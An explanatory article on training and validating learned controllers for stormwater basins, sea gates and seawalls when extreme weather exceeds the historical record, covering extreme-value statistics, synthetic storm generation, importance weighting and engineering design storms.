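# Learned controllers and record-breaking weather: training and validation when the climate is changing

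## What a controller learns from past weather, and what the record leaves out

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a rule that turns what a system observes into an action, such as opening a gate. Machine learning fits the rule to data, rather than an engineer writing it out. Such controllers run, or may soon run, some drainage gates, reservoirs, power grids and vehicles. Where weather drives the system, the controller's training record consists of past or simulated storms. The record rarely covers more than a few decades, which is short compared with the time between the worst storms. It also comes from a changing climate, so past storm frequencies are no longer reliable estimates of present ones, a condition statisticians call nonstationarity.

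### One gate on one basin

A stormwater basin is a pond that holds runoff from streets and roofs and releases it slowly through a gate. In *Deep reinforcement learning for the real time control of stormwater systems* (2020), Mullapudi, Lewis and colleagues trained a controller for such a gate on a computer model of a drainage network in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score after each one, and shifts towards the actions that scored well.

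The controller observes one number, the height of the water in the basin. Its action is the opening of the gate, from 0 to 100% in steps of 1%. The simplest of the three scoring rules they tried gives +1 whenever the outflow stays at or below 0.10 cubic metres per second, a limit meant to protect the stream below from flooding and erosion. It gives −1 when the outflow exceeds that limit and −10 when the water in the basin rises above 3.5 metres and floods. (Engineers often write the same thing with the sign reversed and speak of a cost.)

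These aims conflict. A closed gate keeps the outflow low and fills the basin, which may earn points for an hour and then lose many more. So the program has to estimate how good an action is over the rest of the storm. It stores this estimate as a value q(s, a), the total score it expects after taking action a at water level s, with later points counting somewhat less than immediate ones. After each step it corrects the estimate:

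q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

Here r is the score just received, s′ is the new water level, γ is the discount on later points, and α sets the size of the correction. The maximum runs over all the openings a′ available at the new level. Each update moves the old estimate slightly towards the score received plus the best value expected from the new level. Early in training, the program often picks an opening at random in case it finds a better one, but later it rarely does. The finished policy chooses the opening with the highest q at each water level. A neural network holds the values because a table of every level and opening becomes unmanageable with several gates.

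The controller trained repeatedly on a single storm of 63.5 mm in six hours, a size that Ann Arbor should see about once in 25 years, so everything the network learned depends on how that storm unfolded. When the water in the basin is at two metres, the inflow may be about to fall in the training storm but still be rising in a larger one, and a controller that observes only the water level cannot tell the two apart. At levels the training storm never reached, the network still produces an output and the gate still moves, but no score ever corrected that output during training. Whether learned models still extrapolate sensibly is an empirical question.

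Mullapudi and colleagues worked only in simulation, and thought it unwise to let a program that learns by making mistakes control a real watershed. Their method allows training on more than one storm, but the example shows that the controller learns about weather only from the storms used to train it.

### The controller and the forecast

The Ann Arbor controller used no forecast, but many systems use one. A learned forecast model only predicts weather, river flow or demand, while a controller acts, with or without a prediction. The two have separate training records, and either can fail independently of the other.

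Human operators now open and close the 14 gates between Ringkøbing Fjord, on the Danish west coast, and the North Sea. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026) built a simulation of the fjord and fed it three-day forecasts of sea level and wind. They used reinforcement learning to train a control policy in the simulation, and began training a replacement whenever a new forecast arrived, about every six hours. In tests with normal, high and low seas, the learned controllers met the safety requirements, but a baseline controller did not.

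Constant relearning also lets the policy adapt to a rising sea, because each forecast starts from the current sea level. For the streams that feed the fjord, however, the simulation uses historical average flows for each calendar month, which reflect the past climate. It multiplies a base flow of 3,558 cubic metres a minute by a monthly factor, such as 1.45 for January and 0.64 for August. Kristjansen and colleagues note that this ignores extreme rainfall and the melting of deep snow. A policy can therefore be only six hours old and still have had no training on floods from the land.

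AI forecast models also depend on past weather. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that they learn from a few decades of atmospheric states, whereas physics-based models solve equations that have no special limit at the historical record.

The first drainage controllers followed simple rules, such as starting a pump at a set water level. Next came model predictive control, which simulates the next stretch of time at every step and searches for the best action, and then reinforcement learning. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rule-based to Agentic*, added language models that read official rainfall warnings and set the pumps of a sewer network in eastern China, with a separate module for each task. In simulations of ten rainfall events from 2015 and 2016, the system reduced the volume of flooding and sewer overflow by 69% to 91% compared with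 the existing rules. This is good evidence of how it handles ordinary heavy rain, but two years are a tiny sample of the rain a city can get.

### What forty years leave out

To study extremes, hydrologists usually keep only the largest value from each year, the annual maximum, so forty years of daily rainfall become forty numbers. The return period of an event is the inverse of its yearly probability, so a 100-year storm has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. The name misleads people because two such storms can come in successive years, and a century can pass without one. Events this rare belong to the tail of the distribution, the severe end where there are few observations.

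The chance that a 40-year record contains no 100-year storm is 0.99 multiplied by itself forty times:

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

About two-thirds of such records therefore contain no example of the event. For two-year windows like the one in the Chinese test, 98% contain none.

If the climate is unchanging and the years are independent, the largest storm in a fifty-year record is equally likely to fall in any of the fifty years, so the probability that it falls in the last ten is 10/50, or 20%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025), in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate*, state the general rule that in a stationary climate, the nth year of a series sets a new record with probability 1/n.

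Even without any warming, a controller trained on forty years of storms and then used for the next ten has a one-in-five chance of encountering a storm larger than any it trained on.

### When the distribution moves

To see what a changing climate adds, one needs a distribution for the annual maxima. Extreme-value theory supplies a family of them, the generalised extreme-value distributions, which arise as the limit when one takes the maximum of many observations. Each member has a location (roughly where the maxima cluster), a scale (how widely they spread) and a shape (how heavy the tail is). The Gumbel distribution is the member with shape zero. Under it, the probability that a year's largest rainfall stays at or below x is

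F(x) = exp( −exp( −(x − μ)/β ) )

with location μ and scale β. Take μ = 100 mm and β = 25 mm for an imaginary city. The 100-year storm is the x at which F(x) = 0.99, which gives

x = μ − β · ln(−ln 0.99) = 100 + 25 × 4.60 = 215 mm

If both parameters rise by 10%, to 110 mm and 27.5 mm, the chance of a storm above 215 mm in a given year goes from 1% to about 2.2%, so the old 100-year storm now comes about once in 46 years. The new 100-year storm is 236.5 mm. Over 25 years of service, the chance of at least one storm above 215 mm rises from 22% to 42%. If the whole shift happens between the end of a 40-year record and the following decade, the chance that this decade sets a new record rises from 20% to roughly a third.

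A 10% increase is plausible. The climate scientist Erich Fischer, in *How climate change is fuelling record-breaking extreme weather* (2025), puts the overall rise in rainfall intensity at roughly 7% per degree of warming. At that rate, about 1.4 °C of warming would produce a 10% increase.

The Gumbel form is a bigger concern, because daily rainfall typically has a heavier tail. With a shape parameter of 0.15 instead of zero, the same city's 100-year storm becomes 266 mm, and the same 10% increase turns it into a 61-year storm. A heavier tail therefore makes storms much larger but reduces the change in their frequency. Forty annual maxima are too few to determine which shape is right.

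### How often records now fall

Fischer and colleagues compare observations with the 1/n rule using the record ratio, which is the observed frequency of new records divided by the frequency expected in a stationary climate. For all-time daily heat records on land, the ratio was about 4.1 over 2016–2024, reaching 5.5 in 2023 and 6.2 in 2024. For the heaviest one-day rainfall, it was about 1.45 in one global data set and 1.41 in another, over nearly the same period.

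Since 2010, 62% of the land surface has set an all-time heat record and 8% an all-time cold record. If the climate were not changing, the last 15 years of a series running from 1950 to 2024 would hold the record in 15/75, or 20%, of places. In the Pacific Northwest of North America, the yearly maximum of five-day average temperature set 14 records in 75 years, by Fischer's count, compared with about five expected in a stationary climate.

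The rainfall signal is weaker and the data are worse. Extreme downpours cover small areas, gauges miss many of them, and natural variation is large, so the estimate for any one place is unreliable. Still, two data sets built in different ways both show an excess of more than 40% worldwide, and an increase is expected from the physics of a warmer, moister atmosphere.

The margin by which weather breaks a record matters to a controller at least as much as how often records are broken, since a storm one millimetre above the old record is hardly a new situation. Fischer and colleagues call an event record-shattering when it beats the old record by a large margin, typically more than one standard deviation of the annual maxima, and they find that a large fraction of the globe has had such heat since 2000. Some rainfall events have exceeded previous records by 20 to 50%. Warming adds to margins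 of that size but does not explain them alone, since the margins for a heavy-tailed variable tend to grow over time even in a stationary climate.

The frequency of heat records depends mainly on how fast the climate warms. Under a high-emission scenario, climate models project a record ratio for daily heat of about 15.7 by the end of the century. Under two scenarios in which temperatures level off, the ratio falls to about 2.9 and 1.8, below today's value, even though the climate would be warmer than it is now. Emissions policy therefore partly determines how quickly a controller's training data goes out of date.

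### Is stationarity dead?

Hydrologists have argued for nearly two decades about whether engineers should fit a distribution that changes with time and estimate the present risk from it. In 2008 P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues declared in *Science* that "stationarity is dead". Water planners had long assumed that rivers and rainfall vary within fixed limits, which past measurements reveal, and the group argued that human-caused warming had made this assumption unfit to serve as the default.

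The replies were sharp, but few denied that the climate was changing. In *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, published in 2012, N. C. Matalas called the announcement premature. A series with a trend still varies randomly around it, and that variation may well be stationary. Matalas also pointed out that stationary processes with a long memory can drift for decades, and a short stretch of one looks just like a trend.

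Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, treat stationarity as a choice between models. A distribution that changes with time needs extra parameters. If these describe the change correctly, they reduce bias in the estimates but increase variance, because the same few observations must determine more numbers. If the description comes from an unreliable projection, the bias can grow too. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would accept a nonstationary model only where a known mechanism, such as the documented growth of a city, explains how the statistics change. Serinaldi and Kilsby, in *Stationarity is undead* (2015), reanalyzed three published cases on American rivers and reached a similar view. They found that a nonstationary fit may not improve the estimated extremes in practice when the form of the trend is a guess, and they would keep the stationary model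 and report its uncertainty.

Suppose an engineer in the imaginary city knows that the maxima follow a Gumbel distribution and that the climate is stable, and estimates the 100-year storm from forty maxima. By standard theory, the estimate of 215 mm has a standard error of about 16 mm. The 10% climate shift changes that storm by only 21.5 mm. Adding a trend to the fit makes the error larger.

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of “Stationarity is Dead”*, conceded the point about variance, but asked whether planners should ignore a source of uncertainty because it is hard to quantify. They worried more about the opposite mistake, failing to recognise a real trend. In the imaginary city, a 10% rise spread over the forty years lifts the average annual maximum by about 11 mm. A straight line fitted to the data would estimate that rise with a standard error of about 18 mm,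 and the usual significance test would miss it roughly nine times in ten. An engineer who waits for the local gauge to prove the change will probably wait too long. Instead of reading the trend off the local gauge, Milly and colleagues want estimates that combine physical theory, climate models, measurements and expert judgement. They also observed that adding extra uncertainty for the future to a stationary model, as some critics recommend, makes the distribution change over time, so the model is no longer stationary.

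They seem right on that last point, which narrows the disagreement to the practical question of how to widen or shift the distribution when the local data cannot show how. Progress since then has been partial. Shin, Shin and Park (2025) explain in *Building nonstationary extreme value model using L-moments* that standard fits of time-dependent extremes are often too sensitive to large values near the end of the record. A single big storm in the final year can therefore look like a steep trend. Pooling data from neighbouring gauges helps. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (2025) reports robust increases across the western Gulf Coast, where the trend at any single station is too noisy to rely on. Milly and colleagues did not think anyone had found a successor to stationarity.

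Under both camps' assumptions, a learned controller has to cope with rain well beyond what it probably trained on. In half of all 40-year records from the imaginary city, before any change in climate, the largest storm is below about 201 mm. Someone who keeps the stationary model and accounts for its error must allow for a 100-year storm of up to about 246 mm, the top of a 95% confidence interval. Someone who shifts the distribution by 10% gets 236.5 mm before accounting for error.

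Engineers can prepare a controller for storms outside its training record in three main ways. They can train it on synthetic storms from a statistical, physical or generative model, so it practises on heavier rain than the gauges have measured. They can require it to handle design storms, which are fixed events specified by an engineering standard, before it may control a real gate. Or they can let it run in familiar weather and switch to a simpler, more cautious fallback when measurements or forecasts show that a storm is leaving the range of the training record.

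## Training on synthetic storms

Synthetic storms are meant to give a controller experience that the measured record lacks. The Ann Arbor controller trained on only one storm, so it received no scores at water levels that storm never reached. A better algorithm would not supply this experience, and recording enough extreme storms would take too long. To practise on fifty 100-year storms, a controller would need about 5,000 years of measurements from an unchanging climate.

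Simulation can quickly supply storms larger than any on record, and a controller can make mistakes there without flooding anyone. The controllers for Ann Arbor and Ringkøbing Fjord were already trained in simulation, so their designers would only have to change the weather they feed in. An engineer who trains a controller only on measured storms in effect assumes that larger ones have zero probability, which nobody in the dispute over stationarity believes.

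### Weather generators

A stochastic weather generator is a set of probability rules that produces an artificial weather series, usually day by day. A simple one first sets at random whether a day is wet, with a higher chance if the previous day was wet. It then draws an amount of rain for each wet day, and draws each day's temperature from a distribution that depends on whether the day is wet. Engineers fit these rules to local measurements. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* (Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) explains that a generator describes the whole distribution of weather, whereas an extreme-value fit describes only the tail.

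The engineer represents a warmer climate by changing the generator's parameters. In the imaginary city, 10,000 generated years contain about 100 storms above 215 mm, the size expected once in 100 years. Raising the location and scale parameters by 10% increases that number to about 220. British water planners have used generators with altered parameters in a similar way, because they must assess whether supplies would survive a drought expected once in 500 years.

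A weather generator draws its extremes from the tail of the distribution the engineer chose and fitted. Correlations estimated from the data keep rain, temperature and wind consistent with one another, and rules linking one day to the next reproduce the timing of wet spells. The correlations are estimated mostly from ordinary days, so they may be wrong in the worst storms. Changing one variable alone also makes the weather unrealistic. If the engineer raises winter precipitation but leaves temperature unchanged, the series will contain heavy snowfalls that in a warmer climate would fall as rain and run off at once.

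### Pooling forecasts and climate simulations

Forecasting centres start each forecast many times from slightly different initial conditions, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow until the runs no longer resemble one another. In a seasonal forecast, the later weeks of each run simulate weather that could have happened but did not. The UNSEEN method (UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles) pools these runs from the archives. With 25 runs for each of 40 years, a researcher can search 1,000 simulated seasons for extremes instead of the 40 that occurred. *Storylines of unprecedented flood risk using reforecast ensemble pooling* (Bianco, Manzato and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of pooling to floods, using forecasts that a centre has rerun for past dates.

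Here the physics in the forecast model determines the tail of the distribution, so nobody has to choose a curve for the local extremes. The model also computes rain, temperature and wind together at every step, so a simulated storm has winds consistent with its rain and passes over ground that earlier simulated rain has wetted.

Kelder and colleagues note that the archives represent only the recent climate, cover a limited range of ocean conditions, and come from models whose systematic errors change with the length of the forecast. To study a warmer climate, researchers instead pool large ensembles of climate-model runs, usually on a coarser grid.

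### Restarting a simulation before an extreme

Most weather in a pooled archive is ordinary. Ensemble boosting focuses computing on extremes by restarting the model many times from a point shortly before an extreme event.

Thompson, Coumou and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative rainfall storylines for the Western European July 2021 floods*, used it to ask whether the rain that killed at least 220 people could have been worse. From a large ensemble of climate simulations, they chose an event with a weather pattern like that of July 2021. They restarted the model from dates 7 to 20 days before the event, adding tiny random differences to the atmosphere each time. Runs that began too early drifted into different and often dry weather, so they kept only the six start dates 7 to 12 days before the event, which gave 300 runs.

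The wettest day in these runs brought an average of 39.0 mm across the affected region, slightly more than the 37.0 mm observed. The differences were larger over longer periods, with some runs exceeding the 2021 event's three-day or four-day rainfall. In the wettest grid cell, totals reached 149 mm over three days and 158 mm over four. Thompson and colleagues concluded that the real event was near the upper end of what the present climate could produce from that weather pattern.

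Researchers can also repeat boosting, starting from an event that an earlier round produced. Gregory, Hofmann Elizondo and colleagues (2026), in *The 2023 North Atlantic marine heatwave*, began with a simulated ocean heatwave of 269 days, comparable to the 240-day event observed in 2023. They restarted the model on 11 dates, 30 times each. The 330 runs contained 2,323 further heatwaves. Only 1.8% outlasted the original, but one lasted 579 days. Restarting from the 579-day heatwave produced nothing longer, although one heatwave peaked at 4.5 °C above normal, compared with 2.9 °C in the observations. They did not claim to have found an upper limit, since the results depend on one model and its starting state.

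As with pooled forecasts, the equations keep the variables consistent and determine how severe a storm can become. But the boosted storms have no probabilities attached, because the researcher chose the starting situation. *Estimating return periods for extreme events in climate models through Ensemble Boosting* (Bloin-Wibe, Noyelle and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to estimate them, which is roughly to multiply the probability of the starting situation by the share of restarted runs that pass a threshold. If the situation arises once in 50 years and 15 of 300 runs pass, the estimate is 1/50 × 15/300, or once in 1,000 years.

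### AI weather models as storm generators

An AI weather model can replace the physics-based one and needs much less computing. Ashcroft, Poulston and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based seasonal weather ensembles as input for fluvial flood risk*, used a neural network trained on a global reconstruction of the weather between 1979 and 2015. They combined eight start dates in November 2023, nine slightly different versions of the atmosphere for each date, and 14 copies of the network trained from different random settings. This produced 8 × 9 × 14 = 1,008 artificial European winters using 112 hours of graphics-processor time.

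For the Elbe basin, the extreme rainfall patterns in these winters were much more varied than those from the kind of statistical generator that insurers use. When Ashcroft and colleagues fed the weather into a hydrological model, the simulated river flows agreed with the observed climate and extremes.

The tail of the distribution depends on what the network learned from 37 years of global weather and on how it extrapolates, which is disputed for record-breaking events. The network advances 74 variables together in six-hour steps, using learned patterns to keep them consistent and in sequence. A separate network then calculates rain from 20 of the resulting fields, but this rain does not affect the next step. In a physics-based model, rain removes water from the air, and condensation releases heat that can strengthen the storm. Ashcroft and colleagues covered only the climate of 1980–2024,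 so their work offers no direct way to train for a warmer one.

### From storms to training episodes

A controller trains on many episodes, each a complete simulated storm. A runoff model turns the rain into water arriving at the basin, and the controller's score depends on what happens there. The runoff model therefore needs to be accurate for flows that nobody has measured, when pipes are full and water runs down the streets. If it is wrong about those flows, heavier synthetic rain trains the controller on floods that could not happen.

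The simplest way to use the storms is to randomise the conditions between episodes. The designer varies the amount of rain, its duration and the time of its peak, as well as the initial water level and the wetness of the soil. A controller trained on a single storm can score well by exploiting that storm's timing, and randomising prevents this. Drawing each condition independently can create combinations that the atmosphere would never produce, so it is safer to draw whole storms from a physical simulation, along with their temperatures and preceding weather.

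More varied training would push the Ann Arbor controller towards a compromise, because the water level alone does not show whether a storm is ending or still growing. To do better, the controller would need another observation, such as recent rainfall, how fast the water is rising or a forecast.

### Making rare storms common

If episodes follow natural frequencies, 1,000 simulated years contain only about ten storms at or above the 100-year size. Designers can sample such storms more often and then correct for it with importance weights. Let p(s) be the natural probability of storm s, q(s) its probability in training and C(s) the cost of the policy in that storm. The weight and the estimated average cost over n episodes are

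w(s) = p(s) / q(s)

average cost ≈ (1/n) · Σ w(sᵢ) · C(sᵢ)

Suppose a severe storm comes in 1% of years and the designer puts one in half of all episodes. A severe episode then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and an ordinary one 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In this invented example, the standard policy has a penalty of 1 in an ordinary year and 200 in a severe one. The cautious policy releases water early, which breaches the outflow limit more often, and has a penalty of 3 in an ordinary year and 50 in a severe one.

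| Policy | Ordinary year | Severe year | Half-and-half training, no weights | True average, severe in 1% of years | True average, severe in 2.2% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 200 | 100.5 | 2.99 | 5.38 |
| Cautious | 3 | 50 | 26.5 | 3.47 | 4.03 |

Without weights, training would favour the cautious policy by a wide margin, although the standard policy does slightly better on average when severe storms have a frequency of 1%. With weights, the half-and-half sample gives the true average for the standard policy, 0.5 × 1.98 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 200 = 2.99. A designer may want severe storms to count for more than their probability, but should choose that openly, not as a side effect of the sampling.

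Oversampling makes the estimate of what severe storms cost more precise. At natural frequencies, 1,000 episodes contain about ten severe storms, give or take three, so the estimate has an error of about 31%. Half-and-half sampling reduces the error to about 3%.

The last column of the table uses the 2.2% frequency that followed from the 10% shift in the imaginary city. The cautious policy is now cheaper, and the designer can find this out by changing the weights, without simulating new storms. The ranking reverses at about 1.3%. Forty years of measurements are not enough to distinguish 1.3% from 1%, because the corresponding storms differ by only 7 mm and the 100-year estimate has a standard error of 16 mm.

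These frequencies matter most in the hours before the storm's severity is known, when the controller must decide whether to empty the basin. Once a rain gauge shows that the storm is severe, the best opening no longer depends on how often such storms occur.

The same kind of weighting also reduces the computing needed to simulate extreme weather. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, ran 400 parallel simulations of a summer in a physics-based climate model. At intervals, an AI forecast ranked them by how likely each was to end in a heatwave. The algorithm copied promising runs, stopped others and corrected the probabilities for this selection. It estimated return periods accurately up to 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs were reliable only to about 50 years.

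### Choosing storms against the policy

Adversarial training dispenses with frequencies. The designer defines a set S of permitted storms, and a second program searches it for the storm that costs the current policy π the most. The policy trains on that storm, the search begins again, and the process aims at

min over π of [ max over s in S of C(π, s) ]

This can find weaknesses that random sampling would probably miss. For instance, two moderate bursts of rain might be worse than one large burst if the second arrives just after the controller has closed the gate.

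The result depends heavily on S. If S allows any amount of rain, the search will pick a storm that no gate setting could handle, and the policy will learn nothing useful from it. If S is less extreme but still too broad, the policy will keep the basin empty all year. The search may also pick storms that trigger errors in the runoff model, since a numerical fault can make a storm appear very damaging. Restricting S to storms from physical simulations reduces the risk of absurd weather but doesn't correct errors in the runoff model.

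### Mixing light and heavy rain

In *Threshold Effects and Generalization Bias in AI-based Urban Pluvial Flood Prediction* (2025), Hu, Xiao and colleagues tested how much heavy rain a training set should contain. They used a learned forecast model, not a controller. They simulated a residential neighbourhood in a Chinese city under artificial 24-hour storms with return periods of 1 to 10 years. They then trained a neural network to predict the flooded area, using data sets of light storms, heavy storms or both.

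Networks trained only on light rain consistently underestimated flooding in heavy rain. Those trained only on heavy rain overestimated flooding in light rain and needed far more data. Their R² was as low as −17.8 on the smallest data set and rose to between 0.6 and 0.89 on the larger ones. R² measures fit and equals 1 for perfect predictions, but falls below 0 when always guessing the mean would do better. The mixed set gave the most stable results.

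The light-rain networks still reached an R² above 0.95. This average measure of accuracy did little to reveal their error in the heaviest storms, where it would matter most to a drainage operator.

In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the network trained on mixed storms had an easier task than the networks trained on light rain. Its training set contained light and heavy storms and the validation set contained moderate ones, so it had to interpolate between familiar cases. The light-rain networks had to predict storms heavier than any they had trained on. No storm in the experiment exceeded the 10-year size. The results support training on both light and heavy storms, but they are no evidence that a mixed training set prepares a model for storms heavier than those it contains.

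### Learning across sea-level futures

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation*, trained policies for protecting Manhattan from coastal flooding up to 2100, using futures that deliberately differ from the past. Princeton Engineering's *AI technique boosts climate change defenses* puts the number of future sea-level scenarios at roughly 80,000. Every ten years, the policy uses the sea-level rise observed so far to choose the next action, such as raising a seawall. The cost of a strategy is the cost of the defences plus the expected flood damage.

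Feng and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with static optimisation, dynamic programming and Bayesian approaches. The static method, which fixes the wall's height, resembles current practice in New York, where engineers design a wall for the historic 100-year flood plus a projected rise in sea level. Other baselines raise the wall over time, as reinforcement learning does.

For seawalls, reinforcement learning reduced the expected cost by 6 to 36% under moderate emissions and by 9 to 77% under high emissions. When the policy could also flood-proof buildings or move people away from the shore, the cost fell by a further 5% and 15% respectively. The lower ends of the ranges probably better reflect what the learning itself contributed, because a large saving over a weak baseline may come mostly from being able to adjust the wall at all.

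The learned policy also did better than conventional methods at limiting rare, very costly outcomes and at avoiding losses when planners had been misinformed about the state of the climate. Although the outcomes were still simulated, such misinformation is a harder test than another future drawn from the training distribution, and it resembles the situation of a real designer, some of whose assumptions will be wrong.

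Sea level is an unusually favourable case for this approach because it changes slowly and tide gauges measure it well. There are decades in which to find out which future is unfolding, whereas a drainage controller may have an hour. Golugula (2025) also points out in *The Most Cost-Effective Approaches to Protect Against Rising Seas Are Flexible, Adaptable* that people, not computers, would make the decisions. In the same article Robert Kopp, one of the study's authors, explains that someone who builds only once must decide how much weight to give a very high sea level, and that giving it too much or too little is expensive. A drainage controller faces the same choice each time it decides whether to empty the basin before a storm.

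### The inherited tail

The main objection to synthetic training is that a generator fitted to a short record inherits that record's errors. Suppose an engineer fits the imaginary city's forty maxima and estimates the 100-year storm 16 mm, or one standard error, too low. Ten thousand generated years will reproduce that error precisely. The controller will train on many storms from the wrong distribution, and the large sample may give its designers false confidence.

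For the region that flooded in 2021, *Increasing extreme precipitation variability plays a key role* fitted an extreme-value distribution to the preceding 71 years of rainfall, and the 2021 event lay beyond the 1,000-year level. A generator using that fit would produce such a storm less than once in 1,000 years, so a training set of 500 synthetic years would probably contain none. One event cannot prove the fit wrong, particularly when researchers chose the region because it had flooded. But Kelder and colleagues warn that relying on a few decades of records can lead researchers to underestimate extremes systematically. Shifting the generator's parameters by 10% would not correct a tail with the wrong shape.

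Supporters of physical simulation reply that the laws governing air and water also hold in storms that no gauge has measured. Lancelin and colleagues ran their climate model 50,000 times, so they could compare the approaches against known return periods. Extreme-value fits to 400 simulated summers gave ranges that contained the true values, but these ranges were up to four times as wide as those from the AI-guided physical simulation. The AI weather model running alone, though trained on 100 years of the same simulated climate, gave wrong return periods even for heatwaves expected about once a decade.

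That result counts against using AI weather models alone to estimate how often extremes occur. But it comes from one network and concerns heat, and Ashcroft and colleagues used a version adapted to represent extremes better. Training on the whole globe also helps, because a storm that has never struck the Elbe may have a close counterpart elsewhere. Even so, it is safer to divide the work as Lancelin and colleagues did, with AI selecting which runs to continue and a physics-based model producing the weather.

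Physical simulation has limits too, because its extremes may not match those of the real world. Lancelin and colleagues treated their climate model as the truth and did not examine this. The work on the 2021 floods allows such a check. On the model's grid, the heaviest one-day rainfall in the observed event was 97.4 mm, while none of the 300 boosted runs exceeded 84.0 mm. Training a controller on all 300 runs would therefore not have exposed it to a day of local rain as heavy as the one that occurred.

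Each cell of that grid covers nearly 9,000 square kilometres, and the rainfall comes as daily totals, but a stormwater basin drains a small part of one city and can fill within hours. A detailed regional model can simulate rain at that scale, but it takes a lot of computing, and few long runs exist. Engineers can use less computing by fitting a statistical relationship between coarse and local rainfall to local gauges, but then the short gauge record again determines the tail of the rainfall distribution. Adjusting a model's output to match the gauges has a similar effect. Kelder and colleagues add that such adjustments can create spurious extremes and make the variables inconsistent with one another. Physical simulation is therefore most useful for large, slow events, such as heatwaves or several days of rain over a major river, and least useful for a cloudburst over one town.

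For a controller, the objection is stronger against the frequencies of synthetic storms than against the storms themselves. The controller needs examples of a basin that is nearly full and still filling to learn what to do in that situation. An engineer can provide them by scaling up a measured storm, without claiming to know how often such a storm would happen. But deciding how much ordinary performance to give up to prepare for one requires a frequency, and in the worked example a change from 1% to just over 1.3% reversed the choice. Designers can train under several plausible frequencies and compare the resulting policies. If the policies differ, generating more storms from the same model will not show which one to install.

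## Requiring the policy to pass design storms

Dam-safety and drainage engineers would make each such policy handle a design storm from an engineering standard before choosing between them, rather than leave the choice to the people who trained them. Engineers have approved dams, culverts and basins this way for generations. Anyone with the drainage model can rerun the test and check the result, and a city choosing between two controllers can test both on the same storm. The storm also comes from a public body with no stake in the training. A designer who generates both the training and test storms will probably make the same mistake in each.

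Grid operators use a comparable fixed test when they require a network to survive the loss of any single component.

### How engineers build a design storm

An intensity-duration-frequency curve gives the rainfall intensity at one place for each storm duration and return period. Hydrologists draw it by fitting an extreme-value distribution to the annual maxima for each duration and reading off the value for the chosen return period. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes the official curves for the United States. Its current atlas, Atlas 14, covers storms of 5 minutes to 60 days and return periods of 1 to 1,000 years, according to a NOAA flyer.

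The engineer then spreads the total over time. Suppose the curve gives 60 mm for the worst hour, 85 mm for the worst two hours and 100 mm for the worst three. One common method puts the 60 mm in the middle hour, the extra 25 mm in the hour on one side and the last 15 mm in the hour on the other. The resulting storm has the full design rainfall for one, two and three hours at once. Real storms seldom do, so it is a demanding test for its total rainfall.

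Many American communities instead use a standard 24-hour pattern. *A Synthesis of Climate Change Impacts on Stormwater Management Systems* criticises this because it leaves drainage poorly prepared for cloudbursts, which are short and very intense. Ellicott City in Maryland had 168 mm of rain in less than three hours in 2016, and again in 2018. Gauges often missed such events, so the curves may understate them too.

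Some cities allow for climate change in their design storms. Virginia Beach raised its design intensities by 20%, which corresponds to about 2.7 °C of warming at 7% per degree. Auckland ties the increase to projected temperature. Boston, Seattle and others use projected future rainfall, aiming to size each structure for the rain expected at the end of its life.

In the imaginary city, the 20% uplift turns the 100-year storm of 215 mm into a test storm of 258 mm. If the Gumbel distribution is right, that storm has a return period of about 560 years in the old climate and 220 years after the 10% shift. If the tail is the heavier one considered earlier, 258 mm is only an 86-year storm even without warming. The uplift allows for climate change, and it may be too small to make up for a wrong tail as well.

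### Choosing the return period

A structure faces many years of weather, so its owner needs the chance of meeting the design storm at least once in its lifetime. For a return period of T years and a life of n years, with independent years and an unchanging climate, this is

lifetime risk = 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one year without such a storm, and raising it to the power n gives the chance of getting through n years without one. A 100-year storm therefore has a 39% chance of occurring in 50 years. An owner who will accept only a 10% chance over the same period needs a design storm with a return period of about 475 years.

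If the yearly probability changes, the lifetime risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pₙ is the probability in year n. If the probability of 215 mm in the imaginary city climbs steadily from 1% to 2.2% over the 50 years, the lifetime risk is about 55% instead of 39%. A learned policy may have a much shorter life than the basin it controls, since its owner can retrain it, but the owner should then also repeat the test with up-to-date rainfall.

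### Probable maximum precipitation

For a dam above a town, even a 475-year storm is too mild a test. For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams, and later nuclear plants, for the probable maximum precipitation. NOAA defined this as the greatest rainfall physically possible for a given place, area, duration and season. A learned policy for a dam's spillway gates would presumably have to pass the flood that this rainfall produces.

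The procedure starts from a catalogue of extreme storms. An engineer decides which of them could have struck the site, even if they struck somewhere else, and moves them to the site. The engineer then scales up the rain to allow for moister air. If a storm dropped 500 mm when the air column held 50 mm of water, and the column at the site could hold 65 mm, the factor is 65/50 = 1.3 and the storm becomes 650 mm. A further factor adjusts for mountains.

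*Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found weaknesses in every step of the existing methods. Engineers have to judge where else a storm could have occurred, and that judgement usually affects the estimate more than any other. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on how far engineers are willing to move one 1942 storm, which dropped 780 mm on Smethport, Pennsylvania, in four and a half hours, as measured with a mason jar. Observations and models do not support the assumption that rain grows in proportion to the moisture in the air. The methods also include no procedure for climate change or statistical uncertainty.

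The committee also found no compelling evidence that rainfall has an upper limit, and storms have exceeded past estimates of the maximum. It proposed defining probable maximum precipitation as a depth with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period. That would make it a design storm like any other, but much rarer, and officials could revise it as the climate changes.

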